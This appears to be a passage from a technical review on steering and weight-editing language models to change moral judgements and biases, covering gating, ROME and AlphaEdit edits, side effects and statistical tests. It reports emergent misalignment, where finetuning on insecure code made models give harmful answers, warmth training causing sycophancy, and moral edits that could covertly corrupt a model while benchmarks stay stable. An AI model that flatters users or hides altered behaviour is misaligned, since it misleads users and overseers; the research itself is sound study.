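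Closing the gap usefully requires a change that depends on the story. Anthropic's team mention two methods they hadn't tried: multiplying a feature by a constant when it is already active, and setting the stream's component along a direction to zero. In the invented model, the first amounts to dividing the badness by ten and the second to deleting it, so they have the side effects already described.

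Yes–no bias is a better target for a constant push. In Huang's formula, the pull m moves every answer towards the same word. An equal push towards the other word would cancel it and leave the model's stance θ unchanged, if the engineer can find a direction that affects the word but not the stance.

### Blocking one ethical theory

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steered three chatbots released in 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat) between utilitarian and deontological reasoning. Because the two theories often recommend different actions, the team suspected that a model contains points where shared information splits into a utilitarian path and a deontological one. If so, blocking one path just after the split should favour the other without disturbing much else.

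They look for these points in the two main parts of a layer: the attention heads and the feed-forward block, which processes each token through thousands of small units.

1. For each attention head, train a linear probe to predict the answers to moral questions from the head's output. Do this separately with 18,200 deontological examples and 13,700 utilitarian ones from a benchmark called ETHICS. A head that predicts both kinds of answer well enough counts as shared.
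2. In the feed-forward block, find the units whose incoming weights align with the model's output vector for the start of the word "utilitarianism", and those that align with the vector for "deontology".
3. To favour utilitarianism, recompute the units that align only with "deontology" as if the shared heads had produced nothing. These units still receive input from the other heads, and the remaining units work as usual. To favour deontology, do the reverse.

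Yuan and colleagues tested this gating on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The table gives the average probability that a model would name utilitarianism rather than deontology as the basis of its reasoning.

| Model | Unsteered | Deontological path blocked | Utilitarian path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

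Five of the six changes were large and in the intended direction. The exception was Vicuna. Blocking its deontological path should have made it more utilitarian, but its score fell by almost 20 points. Yuan and colleagues call this a "milder response" and link it to how poorly Vicuna's activations separate the two theories. But the score moved the wrong way, so the steering failed. A likely reason is that a unit's alignment with the word "deontology" is a poor guide to what the unit does, so some of the blocked units may have been supporting utilitarian answers.

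The edit also affects more of the model than the idea of a branch point suggests. Under the threshold Yuan's team chose, a layer counts as a branch point if it has a shared head and its two sets of units are not identical. In Llama-2, 25 of the 32 layers meet this threshold. On average, about a fifth of the units in a layer align only with "deontology", and another fifth only with "utilitarianism", so each setting alters thousands of units per layer.

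### The smallest update that meets a chosen weighting

Gating can only favour one theory or the other. To get a mixture, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological, Yuan and colleagues ran the models on about 14,000 more dilemmas, once with each path blocked, and recorded the residual streams. At each branch-point layer they then extracted two directions, u and d, with a technique from the analysis of brain recordings. The ratio of the activations' variance in the utilitarian runs to their variance in the deontological runs is largest along u and smallest along d.

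The method treats the stream's projections onto u and d as scores for the two theories. If the user wants weights w_U and w_D, which add up to 1, the new stream h′ has to satisfy

k × (d − u) · h′ = ln(w_D / w_U),

where k is a scaling constant and the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Many changes to the stream would achieve this. Any movement at right angles to d − u leaves the left side as it was and only makes the change longer, so the smallest change runs along d − u itself. Writing a for d − u and h for the old stream, it is

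change = [ln(w_D / w_U) / k − a · h] / |a|² × a.

For example, suppose a stream has only two numbers, h = (3, 1), with u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and k = 1. The scores are 3 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology, which correspond to weights of 88% and 12%. To make the weights equal, the formula adds (−1, 1) to h, giving (2, 2). To make them 80% and 20%, it adds only about (−0.31, 0.31).

Unlike a constant push, this update shrinks to zero as the stream approaches the target. The engineer also doesn't have to guess a strength, since the weights always lie between 0 and 1. But the update forces the difference between the two scores to the same value at every step of every answer, even when the model is solving an arithmetic problem. An equivalent update for badness would assign the same badness to Bill's deadly gadget and to a helpful one.

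Calibration was good on Llama-2. Across eleven weightings from 0% to 100% utilitarian, the measured probability missed the target by an average of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 on Vicuna and 9 on Yi. On Vicuna, the update alone could not reliably distinguish targets above 50% from those below it, so the team applied the gating first. This combination reached 99.9% when set to fully utilitarian, so the awkward result in the table comes from gating alone, not the combined method.

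Simply stating the weights in the prompt, without changing anything inside the model, worked as well at the two extremes. Llama-2 and Vicuna both came within 0.1 points of the target at 100% and at 0%. Prompting failed at intermediate weights, and its average error on Llama-2 across the whole range was about 15 points. A developer who only wants a model to give utilitarian reasons could therefore ask for them in the prompt.

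### Which theory the model names

The instructions told each model to give a verdict ("Morally Acceptable" or "Morally Unacceptable"), followed by a one-sentence reason beginning with "From a" and the name of a theory. The main score compares the probabilities of the two theories' names at that point. A second score counts which name appears in the finished answer. Both scores measure which theory the model names after it has given its verdict. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts changed, so a model could in principle give the same verdicts as before while citing a different theory.

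The choice of units makes this worry more serious. The method selects units by their alignment with the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", then measures success by whether the model writes those words, so an edit that only made one word harder to produce would score well.

Two further checks suggest that the edit does more than that. The team showed people 100 answers from each of two models and asked whether each justification fitted the theory it named. They said it did in 81% of Llama-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. That is reasonable agreement, but without the same figure for unsteered models, it is hard to know whether steering made mismatches more common.

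The other check did not name the theories, but asked Llama-2 to choose between never violating rights or duties and maximising overall welfare. It chose welfare 72.7% of the time when the target was 70% utilitarian and 22.6% of the time when the target was 30%. However, the team asked this one question 495 times with the options always in the same order, and a preference for the letter A or B can look like a moral preference. A stronger test would use many dilemmas in which the theories lead to different actions, and count how often the model chooses each theory's action. Lee's paired dilemmas would suit this test because they would also show whether a more utilitarian setting reduces omission bias or just makes the model say "yes" more often.

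### General ability under moral steering

Yuan and colleagues tested general ability with school mathematics problems (GSM8K), trivia questions (TriviaQA), and translation between French and English in both directions. They chose tasks that require written answers because their update acts at each step of writing, so a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU would barely test it. Their tests match the edit better than those in the layer-patching experiment, which used four multiple-choice benchmarks.

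Scores stayed largely intact at most weightings but dropped noticeably on Vicuna and Yi as the setting approached fully deontological. The formula partly explains this. The required difference between the two scores, multiplied by k, is 1.4 for weights of 80% and 20%, 4.6 for 99% and 1%, and 6.9 for 99.9% and 0.1%. At 100% it would be infinite if the team didn't add a small constant to both weights. The required difference therefore rises steeply near both ends of the range, including the deontological end, where the drops occurred.

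This doesn't explain why only steering towards the deontological end did harm. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism before steering, so the deontological end may have been further from where they started. But Llama-2 leaned towards utilitarianism slightly more than Yi, and the team noticed no comparable drop in Llama-2.

Some of the damage may also be a failure to follow instructions. Under the calibrated update, Vicuna broke the required answer format more often at both ends of the range, and Yi did so at the fully deontological end. With gating alone, about 1% of Llama-2's answers broke the format, compared with 5% to 6% of Vicuna's and 11% to 15% of Yi's. The team excluded these answers when counting which theory each model named, so the steering scores cover only answers in the required format.

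GPT-4o rated the coherence of steered answers at 4.88 out of 5 for Llama-2, 4.58 for Vicuna and 4.08 for Yi. These are decent scores, but without ratings of the unsteered models, we can't tell whether steering caused Yi's lower score.

Yuan and colleagues contrast their results with *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which steers character traits and reports that steering a model while it runs can weaken its general abilities. Yuan and colleagues adapted that method as one of their comparisons, choosing a single best layer and taking the directions from prompts that asked for each theory by name. On Llama-2, the adapted method's average error was about 10 points, more than four times that of their own method. They didn't publish a matched test of general ability for the two methods, so it isn't clear that theirs also does less harm to general abilities.

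### Side effects that benchmarks miss

A model can keep its mathematics and trivia scores and still change in many other behaviours. To find out how common this is, Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along directions for behaviours such as concision, thoroughness and initiative. They kept the 47 to 52 directions per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. For each direction, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours.

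Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a reliable side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was modest, a difference of 0.20 to 0.25 points between the lowest and highest doses, but the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. These effects all appeared at doses too low to make the text degenerate.

A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. A steering direction meant to change a moral judgement could therefore work partly by making the model explain less. Answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so trimming the answers to equal length wouldn't remove the problem. Roughly half of the reliable side effects stayed much the same when Ong and colleagues removed the trade-off from the data.

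Engineers sometimes try to predict steering's side effects by checking whether two directions are similar. Ong and colleagues tried several similarity measures, and the best explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. Ong's team instead used unsteered text to estimate how a direction changes as it passes through later layers. Among the major side effects this method flagged, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. It could help an engineer decide what to test, but it is wrong too often to replace testing.

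Anthropic's older study found the same problem with biases. Raising the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased Claude 3 Sonnet's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The team had identified the features by the texts that activate them, which did not reliably predict the effects of strengthening them.

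More encouragingly, two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to lower the scores for all nine social biases on a standard test. The neutrality feature may have slightly reduced accuracy on the same test, perhaps because it made the model less willing to commit to an answer. The multiple-perspectives feature kept accuracy steady, so it is the better candidate. The team estimated accuracy from ten samples per question and could have missed small losses.

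### Replacing the connections behind a bias

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen tried a more forceful edit on the pretrained GPT-2 and Llama-2 models. They gave the models prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and ranked the connections between components by how much each contributed to a positive or negative next word. They then replaced the values carried by the top 400 to 3,000 connections with values from an altered prompt. They did the same for gender stereotypes about professions.

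The edits' effect on other abilities varied widely. In GPT-2 Small, one version of the edit reduced nationality bias by 36%, but it also lowered performance by 23% on judging grammar and by 20% on recognising names. In Llama-2, another version reduced nationality bias by 35% and changed performance on both tasks by only 0.01%. The prompts for that version began with "As expected". Without those words, and with nothing else changed, the edit reduced the bias by only 9% and the grammar score by 2%. Edits for gender bias in Llama-2 reduced it by 25% to 29% and lowered performance on the two tasks by 4% to 7%.

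Chandna and colleagues take the losses as evidence that bias and language ability share components. But overwriting thousands of connections might damage a model no matter which ones are chosen. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison by also overwriting equal numbers of randomly chosen connections. It studied how pretrained models tend to continue "We are so" more positively than "They are so". The table shows the percentage reductions when 1% of the connections were overwritten. HellaSwag is the benchmark that tests whether models can predict how everyday scenes continue.

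| Model | Bias, targeted | Bias, random | HellaSwag, targeted | HellaSwag, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8 | 5.7 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.4 | 6.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

Targeting clearly affected the bias but made little difference to the damage, which was severe in Llama-2 with or without it. Overwriting ten times as many connections in Llama-2 increased the reduction in bias only from 26.4% to 27.0%.

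Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability, but their results don't support this very well. They had planned to infer entanglement if the targeted edit did broad damage relative to the random one, but the two did about the same amount of damage on HellaSwag. The bias connections seem to matter to general ability about as much as other connections do, and the method does great harm whichever connections it edits. The team also acknowledge that bias may have fallen partly just because the model's predictions got worse in general.

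In Ong's experiment, steering along random directions moved the behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical side effect. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that the kind of intervention matters a great deal. Adding a short vector leaves most of the stream as it was. Overwriting 1% of Llama-2's connections replaces more than 5,000 signals at once with values from a different prompt, so later layers receive combinations that would rarely, if ever, occur in normal use. The number of layers seems less important, since Yuan's calibrated update acts at 25 layers of Llama-2 without a noticeable loss at most settings.

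An engineer would also have to repeat the search for the right connections after further training. When Prama's team finetuned Llama-2 on the works of Shakespeare, only 2% of the 300 connections that had contributed most to its positive sentiment toward "we" were still among the top 300.

One way to reduce side effects is to steer only on text where it is needed. Anthropic's team suggest changing one feature only while another is active, and steering the model's answer without changing how it processes the question. If a detector for moral questions controlled the steering and had no false positives, answers to algebra problems would stay exactly the same. But the steering would still be active when a user asks how serious a harm was, or what twelve jurors would say about the chairman, and these are the answers that an edit to the Knobe gap is most likely to change.

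## Changing the weights, and how narrow changes spread

Editing a model's weights changes its behaviour for everyone who runs the edited model, without any extra code, whereas steering works only while someone applies it. An engineer can calculate new values for a few matrices or train the model further on a small set of examples. With either method, the model may lose general ability, as happened in many early experiments on editing facts, or it may keep its benchmark scores but behave differently in situations unrelated to the edit.

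Most of the evidence on calculated edits comes from open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, while research on narrow training includes models with up to 397 billion. None of these experiments measured the Knobe gap, but two of them edited other moral judgements directly.

### How to calculate an edit

Researchers developed calculated edits to correct false or outdated facts without retraining. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a matrix in one feed-forward block as a lookup table. The block turns the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, into a vector called a key, and the matrix W turns that key into a value that carries facts about the subject. To move the tower to Rome, ROME works out a value v that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes W so that the tower's key k returns v. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the update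 in a simplified form:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

The same matrix also handles every other subject. If another subject has the key q, its value changes by

(v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k).

If the Eiffel Tower's key is k = (1, 0) and another subject's key is q = (0.6, 0.8), the other subject's value moves by 60% of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower. The edit leaves a value unchanged only when its subject's key is at right angles to k.

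*AlphaEdit* (2024) is designed to prevent this side effect for facts that the engineer wants to keep, using a projection much like the one in Sun's safety training. In the example, the update would respond only to (0.64, −0.48), the part of k at right angles to q, so the value for q would not change. But the change to the matrix would have to be 25% larger to move the tower, and it would have to be larger still if k were closer to the keys of protected facts. The method also protects only the sample of facts that the engineer used to calculate the projection.

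### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME edits layers chosen by causal tracing, a relative of layer patching. An experimenter adds random noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers whose restored activations raise that probability again presumably carry the fact.

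The layers where tracing locates a fact are not reliably the best ones to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, then used the editing method ROME to overwrite each fact at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. The tracing results explained 1.6%, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this also means an engineer can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, including those where tracing finds no sign of it.

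Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for truthfulness, which is closer to a moral trait than a single fact is. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple steering at those heads made answers more truthful and informative, and steering at random heads had much less effect. But when they trained the best small edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well as the chosen one, which weakens the evidence that the 16 heads are special. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 worked about as well as training across all the heads.

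So a successful patch at layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show that an engineer should edit the weights there, nor would a successful edit be evidence that the Knobe effect was located there. An engineer who only wants to change the model may not need to locate the bias first. But the side effects may still depend on where the edit is made, so the engineer would have to compare several locations.

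### Edits that damage the whole model

Early tests of fact editing checked whether the model gave the new fact, whether it still did so when the question was reworded, and whether a few unrelated facts had stayed the same. They usually didn't measure general ability. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using eight tasks that included mathematics, summarization and dialogue. A single edit with one method, KN, changed less than 1% of LLaMA-1's parameters and brought its scores on every task close to zero. With ROME, scores fell more gradually as edits accumulated.

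A single ROME edit could also ruin a model, though this was rare. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied edits from a standard collection one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model. They found 77 edits that ruined GPT-2 XL, 85 that ruined GPT-J and 21 that ruined Llama-2-7B. They detected the damage through perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 68 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 68 equally likely words. The table compares two edits to GPT-2 XL. Locality is the usual test of whether an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged, and a perfect score is 1. PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge with two-option questions, so guessing scores 0.5.

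| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.39 | 0.708 |
| Maker of a product called Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,274.74 | 0.546 |
| Home of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68.38 | 0.708 |

The locality test gave the badly damaged model a perfect score and the undamaged model a zero. Its questions were too few and too easy to represent everything else the model does.

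Most edits were harmless. When Yang's team used ROME to make 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, the model's score on part of MMLU went from 36.9% to 36.8%. With 107 of the dangerous edits, it fell to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the dangerous edits mostly concerned subjects that were single common words at the start of the prompt. A low average risk doesn't mean a particular edit is safe, but checking perplexity after each edit takes little compute and would catch a collapse like this.

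Later methods limit the damage. RECT, from Gu's team, keeps the entries of an update that change the weights most in relative terms and sets the rest to zero. It substantially reduced the side effects and retained over 94% of the editing performance. AlphaEdit's projection has had more independent testing. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that it could make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with about 99% success, and that general ability stayed fairly stable up to 3,000 edits.

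In their longer runs, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, the success rate had dropped to about 48% or 49% in all four models they tested, perhaps because the edits had used up the directions that the projection leaves free. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-J, whose success rate was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, though Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery was real. In a comparison run by its developers, a newer method kept most general scores close to their original level after 10,000 edits, while scores under rival methods fell sharply after 5,000 (*HiEdit*, 2026).

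AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2-2B, where only 45% of edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a calculated change doesn't arrive at its planned size. If they are right, the rescaling is also an obstacle to editing the Knobe effect with AlphaEdit in the Gemma-2 models, which had the largest Knobe gaps of those Raimondi's team tested.

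### Editing moral judgements directly

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a single edit can remove a moral bias. Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 moral edits in the format used for editing facts. One edit changes what cheating on an exam demonstrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". The new judgements are deliberately odd, on the theory that a method that can instil them could also instil better ones. The main experiments used GPT-2 XL, a pretrained model from 2019. The table shows how often the model gave the new judgement after each edit, in the original wording and in paraphrases.

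| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning of one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |
| LoRA | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% |

ROME's edits always worked on the original wording but usually failed when the prompt described the same action in other words. The new judgement was attached more to the phrase "cheating on an exam" than to the act. Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA's better results may mean that models store morality less locally than facts. A simpler explanation is that they used the action phrase as ROME's subject, so a new phrase produced a different key. Either way, an engineer using ROME to change how a model rates indifferent people like Bill might need a separate edit for every story, and the number of edits could approach the range where models break.

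Ripa and Davies did not test general ability. They checked neighbouring judgements and found almost no change, but they call this check limited.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether moral edits affect a model's other moral judgements and its general ability. They edited a model's response to one moral scenario, making it more or less ethical, and then measured the model's accuracy on others. The scenarios came from a benchmark of 1,001, drawn from ten datasets. In one, a student discussing a group project can share the credit or exaggerate his own part. A single edit could raise or lower a model's moral accuracy on scenarios that were not part of the edit. Judgements about justice and virtue were the easiest to change, while judgements about duties were harder.

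General scores barely changed. The table compares Llama-3-8B before editing with the average after five separate ROME edits towards harmful behaviour.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no facts) | 62.20% | 61.76% |
| NaturalQuestions (short factual answers) | 33.00% | 33.52% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.60% | 99.56% |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.20% | 84.56% |

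The mathematics score is suspiciously high for a model of this size that was prompted to answer with only a number, and a score so close to the maximum can't reveal much damage. The other three tests make a general collapse unlikely, so the moral changes probably did not come from the model getting worse at everything. Huang's team ran these tests partly to find out whether someone could corrupt a model without its users noticing, since stable benchmark scores would hide such an attack.

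### The same exam score after a thousand edits

Sometimes a stable score hides a lost ability. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 fact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested 174 facts that the edits had not touched. For each one, the model read a passage that agreed with what it remembered or contradicted it. Some of the contradictions were genuine updates, and others were false. Anand compared the probabilities of the two answers:

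preference for the alternative = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer).

A strong preference in either direction counts as a confident decision. A useful model's confident decisions are right more often, so a system built on it can answer when confidence is high and otherwise ask a person. The last column shows how much editing increased such a system's error rate, averaged over the range from answering only its most confident cases to answering all of them.

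| Change to the weights | MMLU | Perplexity | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT (ROME extended to several layers) | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 30.70 | 0.164 |

The gentle LoRA edits left the MMLU score identical to four decimal places. But the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2% among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident. Accuracy also fell from 59.2% to 47.1% when Anand had the model answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which were outdated or deceptive.

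General damage doesn't seem to explain this. Random noise that cut MMLU to 0.3725 added less error than MEMIT, which left MMLU at 0.6050. But the gentle LoRA edits tripled the model's perplexity, so Anand's claim that they don't reduce accuracy holds for MMLU but not for predicting text. The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B, though its size there varied threefold with the order of the edits.

MEMIT changed five layers, and testing them one at a time would have missed the cause. Applying any one layer's update alone did essentially nothing, and undoing any one update removed only about half the effect on how widely the model's preferences varied from fact to fact.

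A model edited with AlphaEdit scored 0.2750 on MMLU, close to guessing, even though every edit succeeded. Two other combinations of model and editing method showed the same pattern. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with a 99.8% success rate, but they ran their tests of general ability on other models, so this result doesn't show that Qwen2.5-3B still worked properly.

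### Training on a narrow set of examples

Further training is easier to apply to a moral bias than a calculated edit, because the engineer needs only examples of the desired answers, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the best-known example, from Betley and colleagues (2025), who finetuned chatbots on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but some also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

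The wider change in behavior seems to depend on the model giving bad code to someone who has no reason to want it. Finetuning on code is not enough to produce the change, since training on secure code did not cause it. Flawed programs are not enough by themselves either, since training on insecure code had no such effect when the request presented the code as educational.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two larger Qwen models, with 235 and 397 billion total parameters. The researchers asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score how well aligned the answers were. Scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code. The researchers trained all the weights of the GPT models but only a rank-32 LoRA update for the Qwen models, so restricting the update this way did not keep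 the change narrow. Eight questions are enough to show that the behaviour spread beyond code, but not how far. The alignment scores also don't measure mathematical ability or factual knowledge, which an engineer would have to test separately.

The training data need not contain anything harmful. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for producing the warmer answers were to add things such as reassurance, caring language and validation of the user's feelings, while keeping every factual detail, equation and block of code the same. If the rewriting followed these instructions, the models became less reliable by training on answers that were as accurate as the originals.

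A warm model that agrees with a user's false belief may have lost the ability to identify the belief as false, or it may still have that ability and agree anyway. The second problem is a change in behaviour and, as with habitual refusals, would probably be easier to repair.

Finetuning a model only to teach it a task can also change its moral bias. *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias* (Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues, 2024) measured how far models agreed with written norms before and after such finetuning. An existing bias could shrink or grow, even when the training presented opposing views, so an engineer can't assume that training on examples that contradict a bias will reduce it. Some models also became inconsistent, reversing their answers after a slight change of wording, so a lower average bias could result from these reversals.

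### Why a narrow change might spread

One proposed explanation is that strengthening a general trait fits the narrow data more easily than learning a special rule. Suppose a model's tendency to write insecure code is

0.9 × malice + 0.3 × code rule,

where malice is a trait that affects many kinds of answer and the code rule affects only programs. Both start at zero, and the training examples require a total of 1. Each training step changes a number in proportion to its influence on the result, so malice rises three times as fast as the code rule. Training stops with malice at 1 and the code rule at 0.33. Malice supplies nine-tenths of the insecure code, and it also affects the model's advice about marriage.

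A narrow solution exists, with malice at zero and the code rule at 3.33, but it requires a much larger change. Training would reach it only if something kept malice low, such as extra examples of kind answers to other questions. The explanation also fits the result for educational requests. Writing insecure code for a student who asked for it requires no malice, so training on those requests should not increase it.

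Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data at least as well and remained better aligned on other questions. This supports the explanation only weakly, because narrow solutions might still be easy to reach by other means. They also found moderate to high overlap between how training changed activations on the training prompts and how it changed them on unrelated test questions. A strengthened trait would produce such overlap, but so would a general weakening of the model's earlier safety training.

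*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours that second account and describes narrow finetuning as eroding a model's alignment. If erosion were complete, the finetuned model should behave like the pretrained one. Zhang's team found that the two models' alignment scores usually differed in both average and spread, which counts against complete erosion. The scores showed some signs of rising and falling together across questions, so partial erosion remains possible. The misalignment was also uneven, and activations recorded before the narrow training could predict which questions it would affect. If a single trait is responsible, its influence must vary considerably between questions.

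The same reasoning applies to training away the Knobe gap. Let the invented model's badness number be a sensitivity s times how severe the outcome really is, and let a link k connect it to the rating:

rating = 5 + k × s × severity.

The earlier model has s = 1 and k = 0.4. An engineer trains it to give every story a 5, which requires k × s to reach zero. If the training steps are small, s² − k² stays constant at 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Training therefore brings k to zero and leaves s at √0.84, or about 0.92. The gap disappears, and the model's sensitivity to harm falls by only about 8%.

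A second model, with s = 0.2 and k = 2, gives exactly the same ratings at the start, because the product is still 0.4. But s² − k² is −3.96, so s reaches zero while k stays at about 1.99. The gap disappears here too, and the model can no longer tell harm from benefit. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from the two models' answers. Including questions in the training data about how harmful each outcome was would protect the second model, because it could answer them only by keeping s above zero.

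## What tests would show that no general ability was lost

After a moral bias is removed, a convincing test of general ability has to rule out a loss of a stated size and cover the abilities that the edit is most likely to damage. Reporting no significant drop in benchmark scores is not enough, because on a short test even a large drop could be due to chance. The statistical method for ruling out such a loss comes from medicine. Researchers have recently applied it to compressed language models, whose developers store the weights less precisely to save money and then have to show that the model is still as good. Much of the evidence on hidden changes therefore concerns compression rather than moral edits.

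### Ruling out a loss

Suppose an engineer asks a model the same 100 questions before and after an edit. Seven right answers become wrong and three wrong answers become right, so the score falls by four points. The drop isn't statistically significant, because a seven-to-three split is common by chance. But the 90% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9, and a true loss of eight points fits the data as well as no loss. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns, a non-significant result may mean that two systems are equivalent or just that the experiment was too small.

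A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that nothing was lost. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler and only has to be about as good as the old one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes one such trial, CAP-IT, of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a result only if it ruled out a difference of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the treatment passed.

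For an edited model, the engineer likewise fixes a margin, the largest tolerable loss, before running the test. With a margin of 1 point, the result could look like any of these:

| 90% interval for the loss, in points | Significant loss? | Loss of 1 point ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to 0.6 | No | Yes |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 to 2.2 | No | No |
| 1.3 to 2.9 | Yes | No, the loss is probably larger |

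A report of "no significant drop" could describe either the first row or the third. The second row shows that a real loss can be tolerable. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages in 4 of 12 models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which was within the 10-point margin.

The number of questions needed depends on d, the share of questions where the edit changes whether the answer is correct. Each question gets a value of 1 if its answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the measured loss in accuracy. If the true loss is zero, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that average) is √(d / n) for n questions.

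To pass at the 5% level, the measured loss has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin. Chance raises the measured loss by more than 0.842 standard errors one time in five. A harmless edit therefore passes 80% of the time if the margin equals 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, which gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / margin².

If the edit changes whether the model is correct on one question in ten, ruling out a 1-point loss takes 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 6,200 questions. TruthfulQA's 817 questions are enough to rule out a loss of about 2.8 points, but not a smaller one. These figures assume that the edit does no harm on average. If it lowers accuracy by half a point, ruling out a 1-point loss means distinguishing it from a half-point loss, which takes about 24,700 questions.

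The formula comes from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which uses it to test for equivalence, meaning that the score has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. The formula underestimates how many questions this two-sided test needs. With 6,200 questions, a model with no true change would pass only about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% would take about 8,600. An engineer who is worried only about losses can use the formula unchanged. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies a stricter 2.5% significance level, which would raise the 6,200 questions to about 7,850.

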